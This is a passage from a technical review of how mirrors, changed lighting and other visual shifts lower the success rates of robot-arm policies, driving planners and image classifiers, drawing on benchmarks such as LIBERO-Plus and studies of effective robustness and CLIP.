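Each policy attempted the tasks without a mirror, with one upright mirror, with two upright mirrors at right angles, and on a mirrored tabletop. Two mirrors at right angles can show up to three copies of each object, one in each mirror and a third from light that bounces off both. The starting positions, instructions and success criteria stayed the same. Astra made 40 attempts in each condition and the other policies made 120. The table shows success rates (%) and the average drop in percentage points over the three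 mirror conditions, with its 95% interval.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 (38.3–55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 (34.2–46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 (42.2–58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 (48.3–65.0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 (1.7–20.0) |

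Every mirror condition lowered every policy's success rate, but the size of the drop varied greatly by task and policy. On the mirrored tabletop, VPP2 fell from 15 successes in 15 attempts to none at stacking blocks, but only from 12 to 11 at folding clothes. Awomo-0.5 fell from 13 successes to none at the same folding task.

### Separating reflections from obstacles

An upright mirror is also a physical object that a robot can hit. To separate the effect of the obstacle from that of the reflections, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with matte, granite-textured panels of the same size in the same positions. They tested WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with the panels, using the same layouts and random seeds as before.

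They then looked at the 77 attempts, across the two policies and the two upright-mirror conditions, that succeeded both without a panel and with the matte panel but failed with the mirror. In 47 of these, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the matte panel, so collisions cannot explain all the failures. The share without contact ranged from 50% (11 of 22, for WALL-OSS with two mirrors) to 88% (7 of 8, for the same policy with one).

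But the matte panels did a lot of damage too. Liu and colleagues report how often only the mirror attempt or only the panel attempt failed, and from these counts one can calculate the success rates with matte panels:

| Policy and set-up | No panel | Matte panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one panel | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two panels | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one panel | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
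| Awomo-0.5, two panels | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

Reflections account for only part of the average drop of 47 or 50 points. With one upright mirror, most of the drop would also have occurred with a matte panel, and the reflection itself accounted for about 4 points for WALL-OSS and 8 for Awomo-0.5. With two mirrors, it accounted for about 19 and 33 points.

The comparison also contains some chance variation, since a few attempts failed only with the matte panel. In the one-panel setup, when the robot touched neither surface, WALL-OSS failed seven times only with the mirror and twice only with the matte panel, while Awomo-0.5 failed nine and five times. Differences this small could be due to chance. With two panels, the counts were 11 and one for WALL-OSS and 20 and two for Awomo-0.5, which is much stronger evidence that reflections made the robots fail.

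Liu and colleagues describe two ways reflections could cause these failures: phantom targeting, in which the robot reaches for a reflected object, and spatial mislocalisation, in which it reaches for the real object but in the wrong place. The time the robots spent touching the surfaces provides some evidence of phantom targeting. Among the mirror-specific failures with contact in both conditions, WALL-OSS touched the two mirrors for 44% of the time and the matte panels for 24%. For Awomo-0.5, the figures were 32% and 5%. A robot that keeps reaching for an object that appears to be behind a mirror would show this pattern, but the comparison covers only six attempts for WALL-OSS and seven for Awomo-0.5.

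The mirrored tabletop gives clearer evidence about reflections because it adds no obstacle. However, Liu and colleagues did not test an unfamiliar matte finish as a control, and that might also have lowered the success rates.

### Closing the gripper on nothing

The geometry of a flat mirror suggests how a mirrored tabletop can mislead a robot. The top of a 4 cm block appears reflected 4 cm below the table's surface. To a camera looking down at 45 degrees, that reflection lines up with a spot on the table 4 cm closer to the camera than the block's real top. A robot that treated the reflection as an object resting on the table would reach about 4 cm short.

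To find out how grasps failed, Liu and colleagues analysed recordings of three tasks: inserting tubes, stacking blocks and throwing away bottles. They counted a grasp as empty if the gripper closed and rose by at least 2 cm with no target object between its fingers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the share with at least one empty grasp, first on the ordinary tabletop and then on the mirrored one.

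| Policy | Success rate | At least one empty grasp |
|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 97.8% → 4.4% | 0% → 95.6% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 80.0% → 26.7% | 8.9% → 17.8% |
| WALL-OSS | 60.0% → 28.9% | 24.4% → 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% → 33.3% | 13.3% → 26.7% |

VPP2 made empty grasps in 43 of 45 attempts on the mirrored table, compared with none of 45 on the ordinary one. It still closed the gripper and lifted as usual, but in the wrong place. This is strong evidence of a positioning error, since a policy that had stopped working would probably not close and lift so consistently.

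Other policies failed differently. Awomo-0.5 stacked the blocks in 10 of 15 attempts on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one. Attempts with empty grasps fell from two to zero, while attempts in which it closed the gripper but did not then lift it rose from one to 12, so counting only empty grasps would miss this failure.

### Mirrors around a real arm

Liu and colleagues also tested π0.5 and FastWAM on the Franka arm, with ten trials per task in each condition. The arm's cameras can measure depth, but the researchers turned that function off. The table gives success rates without a mirror, with an upright mirror, and on a mirrored tabletop.

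| Task | π0.5 | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Putting produce in a basket | 90% → 90% → 60% | 80% → 60% → 40% |
| Stacking two blocks | 80% → 30% → 0% | 80% → 0% → 0% |
| Turning over a bracket | 90% → 70% → 50% | 60% → 40% → 0% |
| Inserting a cylinder | 50% → 20% → 0% | 20% → 20% → 0% |
| Overall | 77.5% → 52.5% → 27.5% | 60.0% → 30.0% → 10.0% |

Both policies did best at putting produce in a basket, which tolerates errors of a few centimetres. On the mirrored table, neither policy managed to stack the blocks or insert the cylinder, which require more precision. These results are consistent with reflections shifting a policy's estimate of where objects are. The real-world test had no matte panels, so some of the loss with the upright mirror may have occurred because the mirror was physically in the robot's way.

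### What Astra's results show

Astra's success rate fell far less than those of the other policies. On the eight tasks, it dropped from 65.0% (26 of 40 attempts) without a mirror to 47.5% (19 of 40) on the mirrored tabletop. With one upright mirror, Astra succeeded 25 times, one fewer than without a mirror.

In a pushing test, a T-shaped block touched a mirror, so the block and its reflection looked like one larger shape. The robot had to push the block at least 1 cm and keep a visible gap between the block and its reflection for half a second. Astra succeeded in all 15 trials, WALL-OSS in 18 of 45 and VPP2 in 8 of 45. In one of the three starting arrangements, VPP2 moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre, although the robot touched the mirror about 12 times per trial.

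That test is better evidence of whether a robot can get around an obstacle than of whether it understands reflections. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues let the simulated robot pass through the mirror while leaving the reflection in place. VPP2 then succeeded in all five trials in each of the two arrangements where it had always failed. When the mirror was solid, covering the join between the block and its reflection with a matte patch did not help at all in these arrangements. Apparently, VPP2's pushing movement would have worked if the mirror had not blocked it. The recordings of Astra show it touching the mirror, moving the gripper elsewhere and trying again.

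A third test hid the blocks and cups from the main camera but left their reflections visible. Astra touched the real cups in all 15 trials but completed the task in only two. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed it in 45 trials each, and touched the cups in at most 27% of trials under any instruction. Telling the policies about the mirror did not consistently improve their results. The wrist cameras still had a direct view of some of the objects, so Astra may have found the cups without using the reflections.

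These results are not a controlled ranking of the policies. Astra made one attempt per layout while the others made three, so each of its task scores is based on only five attempts, and a single failure changes the score by 20 points. The starting layouts also differed between some policies. Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes, even without a mirror, so mirrors could not lower its score on that task.

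The policies also ran under different conditions. Astra could make up to 100 decisions per attempt, look at new images after each movement and reason about what had gone wrong. As in its earlier RoboDojo test, it received written task descriptions. The other policies used their standard settings, which generate short sequences of movements. Astra's advantage may come from a better understanding of the scene, more opportunities to recover or the written descriptions, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

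The difference is still unlikely to be chance. The 95% interval for Astra's average drop ends at 20 points, while the lowest interval among the other policies starts at 34. As a complete system, Astra and its tools coped better with mirrors in this test. Limiting the number of decisions would help show how much of the advantage depends on repeated attempts.

A steady success rate can also hide worse behaviour. In the grasping analysis, Astra completed 5 of 15 attempts on each table, but the number of attempts with at least one empty grasp rose from two to four, and the number with a lift in which the object did not clearly follow the gripper rose from nine to 11. These changes are too small to prove that its grasping got worse, but they show how a policy that can try again may finish a task despite making more mistakes.

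Collisions are even easier to overlook, because touching a mirror did not count as a failure. The robot touched the mirror in 55% of Astra's attempts with one mirror and in 85% with two, the highest rates of any policy. This does little harm in a simulation, but a real robot could crack the mirror or damage its gripper and still count as successful.

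## How changed lighting affects robot arms and self-driving systems

The measured effect of changed lighting on robot arms ranges from no detectable loss to the loss of nearly every success. It depends partly on the policy, the cameras and the kind of lighting change. Losses can be large even though a new lamp, unlike a mirror, does not make objects appear in the wrong place.

### Changing the light in simulated scenes

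LIBERO is a popular set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, for example by putting a tin of soup into a basket. The tasks form four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025, several policies succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. To test how much these scores depend on familiar conditions, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven things separately in *LIBERO-Plus*: the lighting, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the background textures, the wording of the instruction, and image blur and noise. They generated 500 variants of each task group for each kind of change, so the lighting scores cover 2,000 variants.

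The lighting variants use four settings in the simulator's scene files:

- The diffuse colour sets the colour of the light that surfaces scatter. A red setting makes every object look reddish.
- The direction of the main light source changes the shading and moves the shadows.
- The highlight strength corresponds to k in the Blinn-Phong formula. A higher value gives more distinct bright spots on shiny objects.
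- A shadow switch determines whether the arm and the objects cast shadows at all.

The table shows success rates before and after the lighting changes and, for comparison, the drop caused by moving the camera. OpenVLA-OFT is based on OpenVLA but outputs several movements at once and also receives images from a wrist camera. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

| Policy | Ordinary scenes | Changed lighting | Drop in points | Drop when the camera moves |
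|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 72.1 | 75.4 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 56.9 | 83.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 49.7 | 78.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 36.1 | 90.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 27.1 | 78.5 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 14.6 | 78.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 73.0% | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 11.3 | 37.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 9.6 | 39.2 |
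| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four groups | 97.6% | 91.6% | 6.0 | 39.7 |

On average, changed lighting lowered these policies' scores by 30 points, while a moved camera lowered them by 62 and a new starting pose by 60. But the average describes few of the policies well. New lighting hurt OpenVLA about as much as a new starting pose did, but it was the least damaging of the seven changes for the version of OpenVLA-OFT in the last row. With 2,000 variants, chance could shift each lighting score by only about two points, so these differences between policies are real, at least on LIBERO's tasks.

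In one of the failures that Fei and colleagues illustrate, a moved light source cast new shadows and the robot misjudged the position of its target. Lighting can therefore cause the same kind of positioning error as a mirror.

### What a wrist camera contributes

Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference between policies to the wrist camera. Removing it from OpenVLA-OFT increased the performance drop under changed lighting from 11 to 27 points, and three policies that use a single fixed camera (OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA) lost between 50 and 72 points.

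To test this explanation, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When all cameras were black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were not simply replaying memorised movements. When only the fixed camera was black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, so the wrist view alone was enough for many of the tasks. The researchers conclude that the wrist view stays relatively stable when the lighting changes and provides cues about shape and contact that do not depend on lighting.

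The blackout test supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a policy can work from the wrist view, but not that lighting alters that view less. A more direct test would render one camera's images under the new lighting and the other's under the old. Measurements on real robots give some reason to doubt that the wrist view changes less. In Cowling's dim room, the wrist camera's images darkened more than the front camera's. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that brightness fell 35% at the wrist camera and 27% at the fixed camera in another dimmed room. Highlights also move faster across the image when the camera is close to the object. The benefit may come mainly from having a second, closer view of the object, even if that view changes as much as the first.

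The benefit also varied by task. Fei and colleagues later filtered their variants into a final benchmark, with 1,142 variants for lighting, and reported results for each group:

| Task group | OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | Without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.3% | 88.4% |
| Object | 73.7% | 85.9% |
| Goal | 93.9% | 85.3% |
| Long | 89.4% | 46.0% |

Most of the wrist camera's advantage comes from the long tasks, and on the Object tasks the policy did better without it. The versions with and without the camera come from separate training runs, which may explain some of these differences.

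Other features of a policy can matter more than the number of cameras. OpenVLA and the reduced OpenVLA-OFT both lack a wrist view, yet one lost 72 points and the other 27. That 45-point gap is almost three times the 16 points associated with the wrist camera.

### What the combined lighting score leaves out

LIBERO-Plus reports one score for all four lighting settings, so it does not show how much damage highlights cause on their own. The settings seem to differ in difficulty. When Fei and colleagues built the final benchmark, they removed variants that all or most of the models had solved. This should have lowered the scores, but the lighting scores of all ten policies rose, WorldVLA's from 29.4% to 43.7%. The team had also rebalanced the mix of settings within each kind of change, and the new mix may have contained fewer of the harder lighting variants. The results do not show which lighting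 settings were harder.

Even a separate score for highlight strength would cover only some effects of shiny surfaces, because the highlight setting brightens the lamp's reflection but does not make a tabletop reflect the objects on it.

The benchmark's five difficulty levels cannot show how performance changes as the lighting becomes more extreme. Fei and colleagues assigned each variant a level based on how many of four policies solved it, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. By definition, those policies score 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5. A variant may have a high level because the lamp setting is extreme or because the task is difficult.

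Lighting can also do more harm in combination with other changes. In a separate test with 2,000 attempts per condition, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 82.1% of attempts under changed lighting and 57.3% with a moved camera. If the ordinary success rate was 97.1% and each change removed the same fraction of successes with or without the other, the combined rate would be

0.821 × 0.573 / 0.971 ≈ 48%

The measured rate was 39.7%. The shortfall was also statistically significant when lighting and image noise changed together, but not when lighting changed with the object layout, background or starting pose. A robot that tolerates a change in lighting may therefore fail if its camera has also shifted.

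By October 2026, the best policies had nearly reached the maximum lighting score. *E0.5* (2026) reports that its world action model scored 98.5% on the lighting variants, the model's highest score among the seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.9% for the ABot-M0 policy, which scored 96.8% on the ordinary tasks. Neither policy had extra training on the altered scenes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on varied scenes, which raised its lighting score only from 92.7% to 94.9%, but its camera-position score from 55.6% to 92.8%.

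Not every new policy can handle LIBERO's lighting changes. Yang and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy, a common method for learning from demonstrations, on 50 demonstrations per task in three of the four groups. Its success rate fell from 87.3% to 40.9% under the LIBERO-Plus lighting variants.

### Two earlier studies with opposite findings

Two studies before LIBERO-Plus disagreed about how serious lighting changes are. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that new lighting was one of the easier changes for a policy on a real robot to handle, and much easier than a new camera position. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that lighting changes were among the most damaging in a simulated benchmark, along with distracting objects and a different colour for the target object.

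Simulations without automatic exposure probably exaggerate the harm from changed lighting, but exaggeration cannot fully explain the results. In LIBERO-Plus, lighting ranks among the most damaging changes for one policy and as the least damaging for another, even though both were tested in the same simulator with the same variants. Lighting tests on real robots, published in 2026, also found large losses.

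### Extra lamps, dim rooms and coloured light on real robots

In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot with dexterous hands, one head camera and two wrist cameras. They trained policies that differed only in their image encoder, using 200 demonstrations per task. Their own encoder, CAIP, learned by matching images with people's hand movements in about 32,000 hours of first-person video. The second, MVP, learned by filling in missing parts of images, and the third came from Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model.

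The tasks were turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts. In one test, the researchers cast shadows across the workspace by adding a bulb in front of the robot. In another, they dimmed the usual lights. The table shows average success rates over the three tasks, with 12 trials per task in each condition.

| Encoder | Usual lighting | Extra bulb | Dimmed lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
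| MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1% | 22.2% | 24.3% |

MVP did worse with the extra bulb than with dimmed lights, while the reverse was true for CAIP. On the soap task alone, the bulb reduced MVP's score from 93.8% to 8.3% and CAIP's only from 100% to 93.8%. These scores probably include partial credit, since no whole number of successes in twelve trials gives 93.8%.

In *Thinking VLA*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy under coloured light. Before the robot moves, the policy, ThinkingVLA, writes a short description of the next step, generates an image of the expected result and reasons about how to reach it. The robot had two arms, one overhead camera and two wrist cameras, and the policy learned each task from 50 demonstrations. An LED lamp lit the workspace in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. They ran five trials per task in each colour, and 20 per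 task under normal lighting for comparison.

| Task | Normal lighting | Five coloured lights |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging up a cup | 90% | 68% |
| Placing two cubes | 85% | 80% |
| Arranging letter blocks | 90% | 48% |
| Making breakfast | 70% | 52% |
| Completing an equation with digit blocks | 90% | 68% |
| All tasks | 85% | 63% |

If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the overall drop is about 11 to 33 points. Lu and colleagues point out that arranging letters and completing equations both require the robot to identify particular blocks, whose appearance changes greatly under coloured light. This fits the large drop on the letter task, but performance fell as much on hanging up a cup as on completing an equation. They do not give separate results for each colour, so the average may combine a small effect of warm white with a much larger effect of blue or green.

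Of the policies used for comparison, π0.5 also fell, from 60% to 28% at making breakfast and from 80% to 56% at completing equations. UP-VLA, which predicts future images like ThinkingVLA, fell from 30% to zero on the first task and from 20% to zero on the second, so predicting images is not enough to protect a policy. Lu and colleagues suggest that ThinkingVLA's predictions were more stable because the part that generates them had trained on altered images, but they did not test this separately.

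### Why the studies disagree

The table compares four lighting tests on real robots. All four robots had at least one wrist camera.

| Test | Lighting change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cowling, four policies | About a tenth of the usual light | 50% → 48% |
| Yang and colleagues, Diffusion Policy | Overhead light replaced by a dimmer lamp from the side | 87% → 23% |
| Sharma and colleagues, CAIP | Extra bulb | 81% → 51% |
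| Lu and colleagues, ThinkingVLA | Five coloured lights | 85% → 63% |

The number of cameras cannot explain why Cowling found almost no effect while the others found large ones. It may explain part of the difference between studies with and without a wrist camera, but the OpenVLA-OFT comparison suggests it contributes about 16 points, much less than the range in the table.

Automatic exposure is a more promising explanation for Cowling's result. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on 50 demonstrations per task, and Yang and colleagues trained it on 40. Both used robots with one fixed camera and one wrist camera. The policy did no worse in Cowling's dim light, but in Yang and colleagues' test it fell from 26 successes in 30 trials to 7 in 30. Cowling's cameras had largely made up for the darker room, whereas the images in Yang and colleagues' test became about a third darker. But their test also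 moved the light to the side, which would have changed the shadows even if the average brightness had stayed the same. Automatic exposure cannot correct new shadows or coloured light.

Severity is hard to compare because there is no common scale for lighting changes. One study cut room light by a factor of ten with little effect on the images, while another made every block look green with almost no change in brightness. Making a change stronger does not always make it harmful either. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the policy GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 62.0%, 66.5% and 61.0% of attempts at three increasing levels of brightness change. When the camera moved instead, the policy's success rate fell from 63% at the first level to 46% and then 29%. Lighting could therefore seem easy to handle in a study that mainly varies brightness, but hard in one that varies the light's direction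 or colour.

Pretraining also matters, but it does not protect a policy by itself. OpenVLA had trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings before it learned the LIBERO tasks, yet it lost nearly all its successes when the lighting changed. OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on the same pretrained model, lost far less. Sharma and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between policies that differed only in the pretrained encoder. With the extra bulb, the policy using MVP kept about a tenth of its original score, while the one using CAIP kept almost two-thirds.

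The choice of measure can also change the ranking. With the extra bulb, the policy using CAIP lost 30 points and the one using Qwen3.5 lost 14, but each lost a little under 40% of its original score. Qwen3.5 therefore looks twice as robust only when the loss is measured in points. CAIP still had the highest success rate in every condition, which matters most to someone choosing a robot.

Small samples make it even harder to rank the changes than to measure each drop in performance. The policy using CAIP scored 51.4% with the extra bulb and 52.8% with two distracting objects instead. With 36 trials in each condition, this difference does not show which change is harder. Results for single tasks are even less certain, since one failure in 12 trials changes the success rate by about eight percentage points.

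These comparisons suggest that the two earlier studies disagree mostly because the researchers tested different policies and changed the lighting in different ways. Neither ranking necessarily holds for robots in general.

### Lighting that changes during a task

In all the robot tests described above, the lighting changed before the robot started. In a home or a factory, somebody may switch on a lamp or walk past a window while the arm is moving. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) suggests that a change during the task could have a different effect. The benchmark tests 17 policies with 22 kinds of change made before a task and 20 made during it. One world action model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts when the camera changed beforehand, but in 60.8% when a similar change came during the task. When the object's destination moved instead, the model did better with a change beforehand (56.7%)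 than with one during the task (29.2%).

A sudden change of light could follow either pattern. The robot may already have grasped the object before the lamp comes on, or the change may interrupt it when it most needs a clear view. The changes made during a task lowered success rates by 26.5 points on average, but this figure combines many kinds of disturbance and does not measure the effect of lighting.

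*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) examines other visual problems that can arise while a robot is working, including degraded images, delayed camera frames and inconsistent information from different cameras. It covers three vision-language-action models (VLAs) and three world action models in about 196,000 simulated attempts, with another 200 on a real Franka arm. The two types of policy had different strengths and weaknesses, so testing one type with one kind of disturbance may be a poor guide to how the other type will perform.

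### Separating the light from the road

A self-driving system must operate in lighting that nobody can control. Its planner, which chooses the car's path, may do worse at night than by day, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of light, because cars often drive on different roads at night, at different speeds and in less traffic.

Let S(a, r) be a planner's score when the scene has appearance a and road layout r. The difference between day and night then has two parts:

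S(day, day roads) − S(night, night roads) = [S(day, day roads) − S(night, day roads)] + [S(night, day roads) − S(night, night roads)]

*The Constant Eye* (2026) separates the effect of appearance from the effect of road layout, so that researchers do not mistake the effect of a difficult junction for the effect of darkness. Suppose a driving planner scores 80 on daytime drives and 60 on night drives. If it scores 65 on night-time versions of the daytime drives, where only the appearance has changed, then appearance accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost. The other 5 come from differences in roads and traffic.

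The comparison works only if both versions of a scene have the same geometry. If a program turns daytime images into night-time ones and shifts a lane marking in the process, the planner may fail because of the shift rather than the lighting. The program may also add visual errors that real night-time images don't contain, which would make the planner look less robust than it is.

Shadows can make lane markings hard to detect even on a familiar road. Suppose white lane paint has an albedo of 0.6, asphalt has an albedo of 0.1, and a tree's shadow receives 15% of the light that falls on the sunlit road. On a scale where sunlit white paper has a brightness of 1, the shaded paint has a brightness of 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 of the sunlit asphalt beside it. A model that recognises lane markings by brightness alone would miss the shaded paint and might follow the shadow's edge instead.

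A small error in direction can become a large error in position. A car that steers 2 degrees off course drifts 70 centimetres sideways over 20 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. The planner can correct the error using later images, but if the edge of a shadow caused the error and the same shadow pattern continues along the road, those images may contain the same misleading edge. A test that scores each image separately, without letting the planner's choices move the car, cannot measure how these errors build up.

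A robot arm stacking blocks should usually make the same movement under any lamp, but a driver should slow down when it is too dark to see far ahead or when the road is shiny with water. A planner that ignored appearance completely would keep to its lane but drive too fast in these conditions. A fair test should therefore check whether the planned path stays the same, but allow the speed to change.

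## Whether more data and larger models help

When a vision model fails under new conditions, engineers often train a larger model on more data. They call this scaling up, a term that covers four different changes. A robot maker could collect more images of the same kind, such as ten thousand more photographs of one kitchen. It could collect more varied images, from many kitchens at many times of day. It could give the model more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Or it could let the trained model use more computation for each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or looking at several images.

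Only more varied images directly address the gap between training conditions and conditions of use. Theory gives little guidance on whether more parameters or computation help, so researchers have to test this. It is difficult to isolate the effect of each because large models usually differ from small ones in several ways at once. DINOv2-g, for example, has more parameters than ResNet-50 and also learned from more images.

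### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted images simply because it is better on all images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one model scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

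To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data)

where β gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimated β from 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness. The fit is a straight line if each accuracy a is converted to log(a / (1 − a)). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

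EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a classifier trained partly on a Google collection of 300 million images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. For that score, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the model's effective robustness, its actual score minus the predicted one, was 1.1 points.

This was one of the better results among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on new photographs. Training on much larger datasets helped in several cases but not reliably. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 reached 2.1 points.

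Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. The models trained on fewer images were less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same. This fits the idea that more images of the same kind do not address the shift gap. However, the experiment did not test datasets larger than ImageNet, which might have a different effect.

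Effective robustness should not be the only basis for choosing a model. On a test that used the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, models trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. It had lowered standard accuracy so much that the models did better on the hardest frames than their standard accuracy would predict. A model with no effective robustness can still be the best choice if its standard accuracy is high enough.

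### A near-linear trend and its exceptions

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely the relation between the two accuracies holds. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and compared their accuracy on standard and shifted data. In many cases the results lay close to a straight line, after a conversion similar to the one above. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved the model along the same line.

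In one test, models estimated the pose of household objects in rendered images, both under the usual conditions and with different lighting and textures. Across 39 models, a line relating performance on the two sets of images accounted for 97.5% of the variation in performance on the changed images. Models that estimated poses better under the usual conditions therefore also did better under the new ones. Because lighting and texture changed together, the test does not show that the same relation holds for lighting alone.

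The fit was looser for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and background. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, which accounted for 88% of the variation among them, and the others followed a different line, which accounted for 54%. For microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, the relation almost disappeared. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on images from a new one.

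Models with higher standard accuracy can even be less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with features irrelevant to the task. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect. In the factory lid example described earlier, if a larger model were better at finding the brightness shortcut, it would score higher on the standard test but lower in the factory.

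### What made CLIP more robust

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web. Training adjusted one encoder for images and another for text until each image matched its own caption better than other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost about six, and it also lost less on ObjectNet and several other shifted datasets.

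*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers that might explain CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and the method of matching images with text.

To test whether training on text makes a model more robust, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the images and text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. Both followed the same trend as other ImageNet models, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Learning from text therefore did not make a model more robust when the images stayed the same.

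In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million Flickr images, a more varied set on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. They took an encoder trained on the images alone and trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a model trained as CLIP was. Its effective robustness was similar, although it had no language model.

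Changing the phrases used for classification did not explain the robustness either. Nor did the matching method, since models trained on ImageNet with related methods had little or no effective robustness. The earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet had already given evidence against the number of images as the cause. This left the kind of images as the main cause. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to greater diversity, but they did not vary diversity by itself. The Flickr collection differs from ImageNet in subject, style and selection as well as lighting, so the experiments do not show how much varied lighting contributed.

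The size of CLIP's advantage also depends on which images count as standard. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that when an earlier comparison used the 15 million Flickr images as the standard instead of ImageNet, none of the models tested, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Some of CLIP's effective robustness may therefore arise because ImageNet is a less natural baseline for a model trained on the wider web. The choice of baseline does not affect CLIP's accuracy on the shifted images, which is what a user would notice.

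### Newer encoders

DINOv3 and other recent encoders are stronger evidence that scale helps than the models of 2020, because DINOv3's performance fell only slightly in factory inspection and it beat ResNet-50 on Leinberger's rendered images. By average accuracy across 28 model set-ups, those images were among the hardest of the tests Leinberger compared, about level with ObjectNet.

These comparisons do not show which kind of scale helped, because DINOv3 differs from ResNet-50 in its architecture, number of parameters and training images, and it learned without labels. Comparing different sizes of the same encoder is more informative. When Leinberger gave the rendered objects uniform plastic colours, accuracy did not rise steadily with size within the DINOv3 family, with DINOv3-B as the exception to the trend. That test changed the colour of the objects, not of the light, but it gives reason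 not to assume that a larger model will always do better.

Leinberger's ranking of the models agreed closely with their ranking on other shifted datasets, but less closely with that on datasets similar to ImageNet. A developer would therefore learn more about how a model handles unfamiliar conditions from a shifted test than from standard accuracy. A model with a good overall score can still have a particular weakness. Even DINOv2 and DINOv3 had trouble recognising objects from directly above, where many robots have a camera.

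### Tests that are no longer unfamiliar

A high score on a shifted test is evidence of generalisation only if the test differs from the training data. For years, researchers measured robustness with ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that adds effects such as noise, blur, fog and compression to ImageNet pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) object in *LAION-C* that web images already contain these effects. They easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images. Models trained on such data may score well because their training images included similar distortions.

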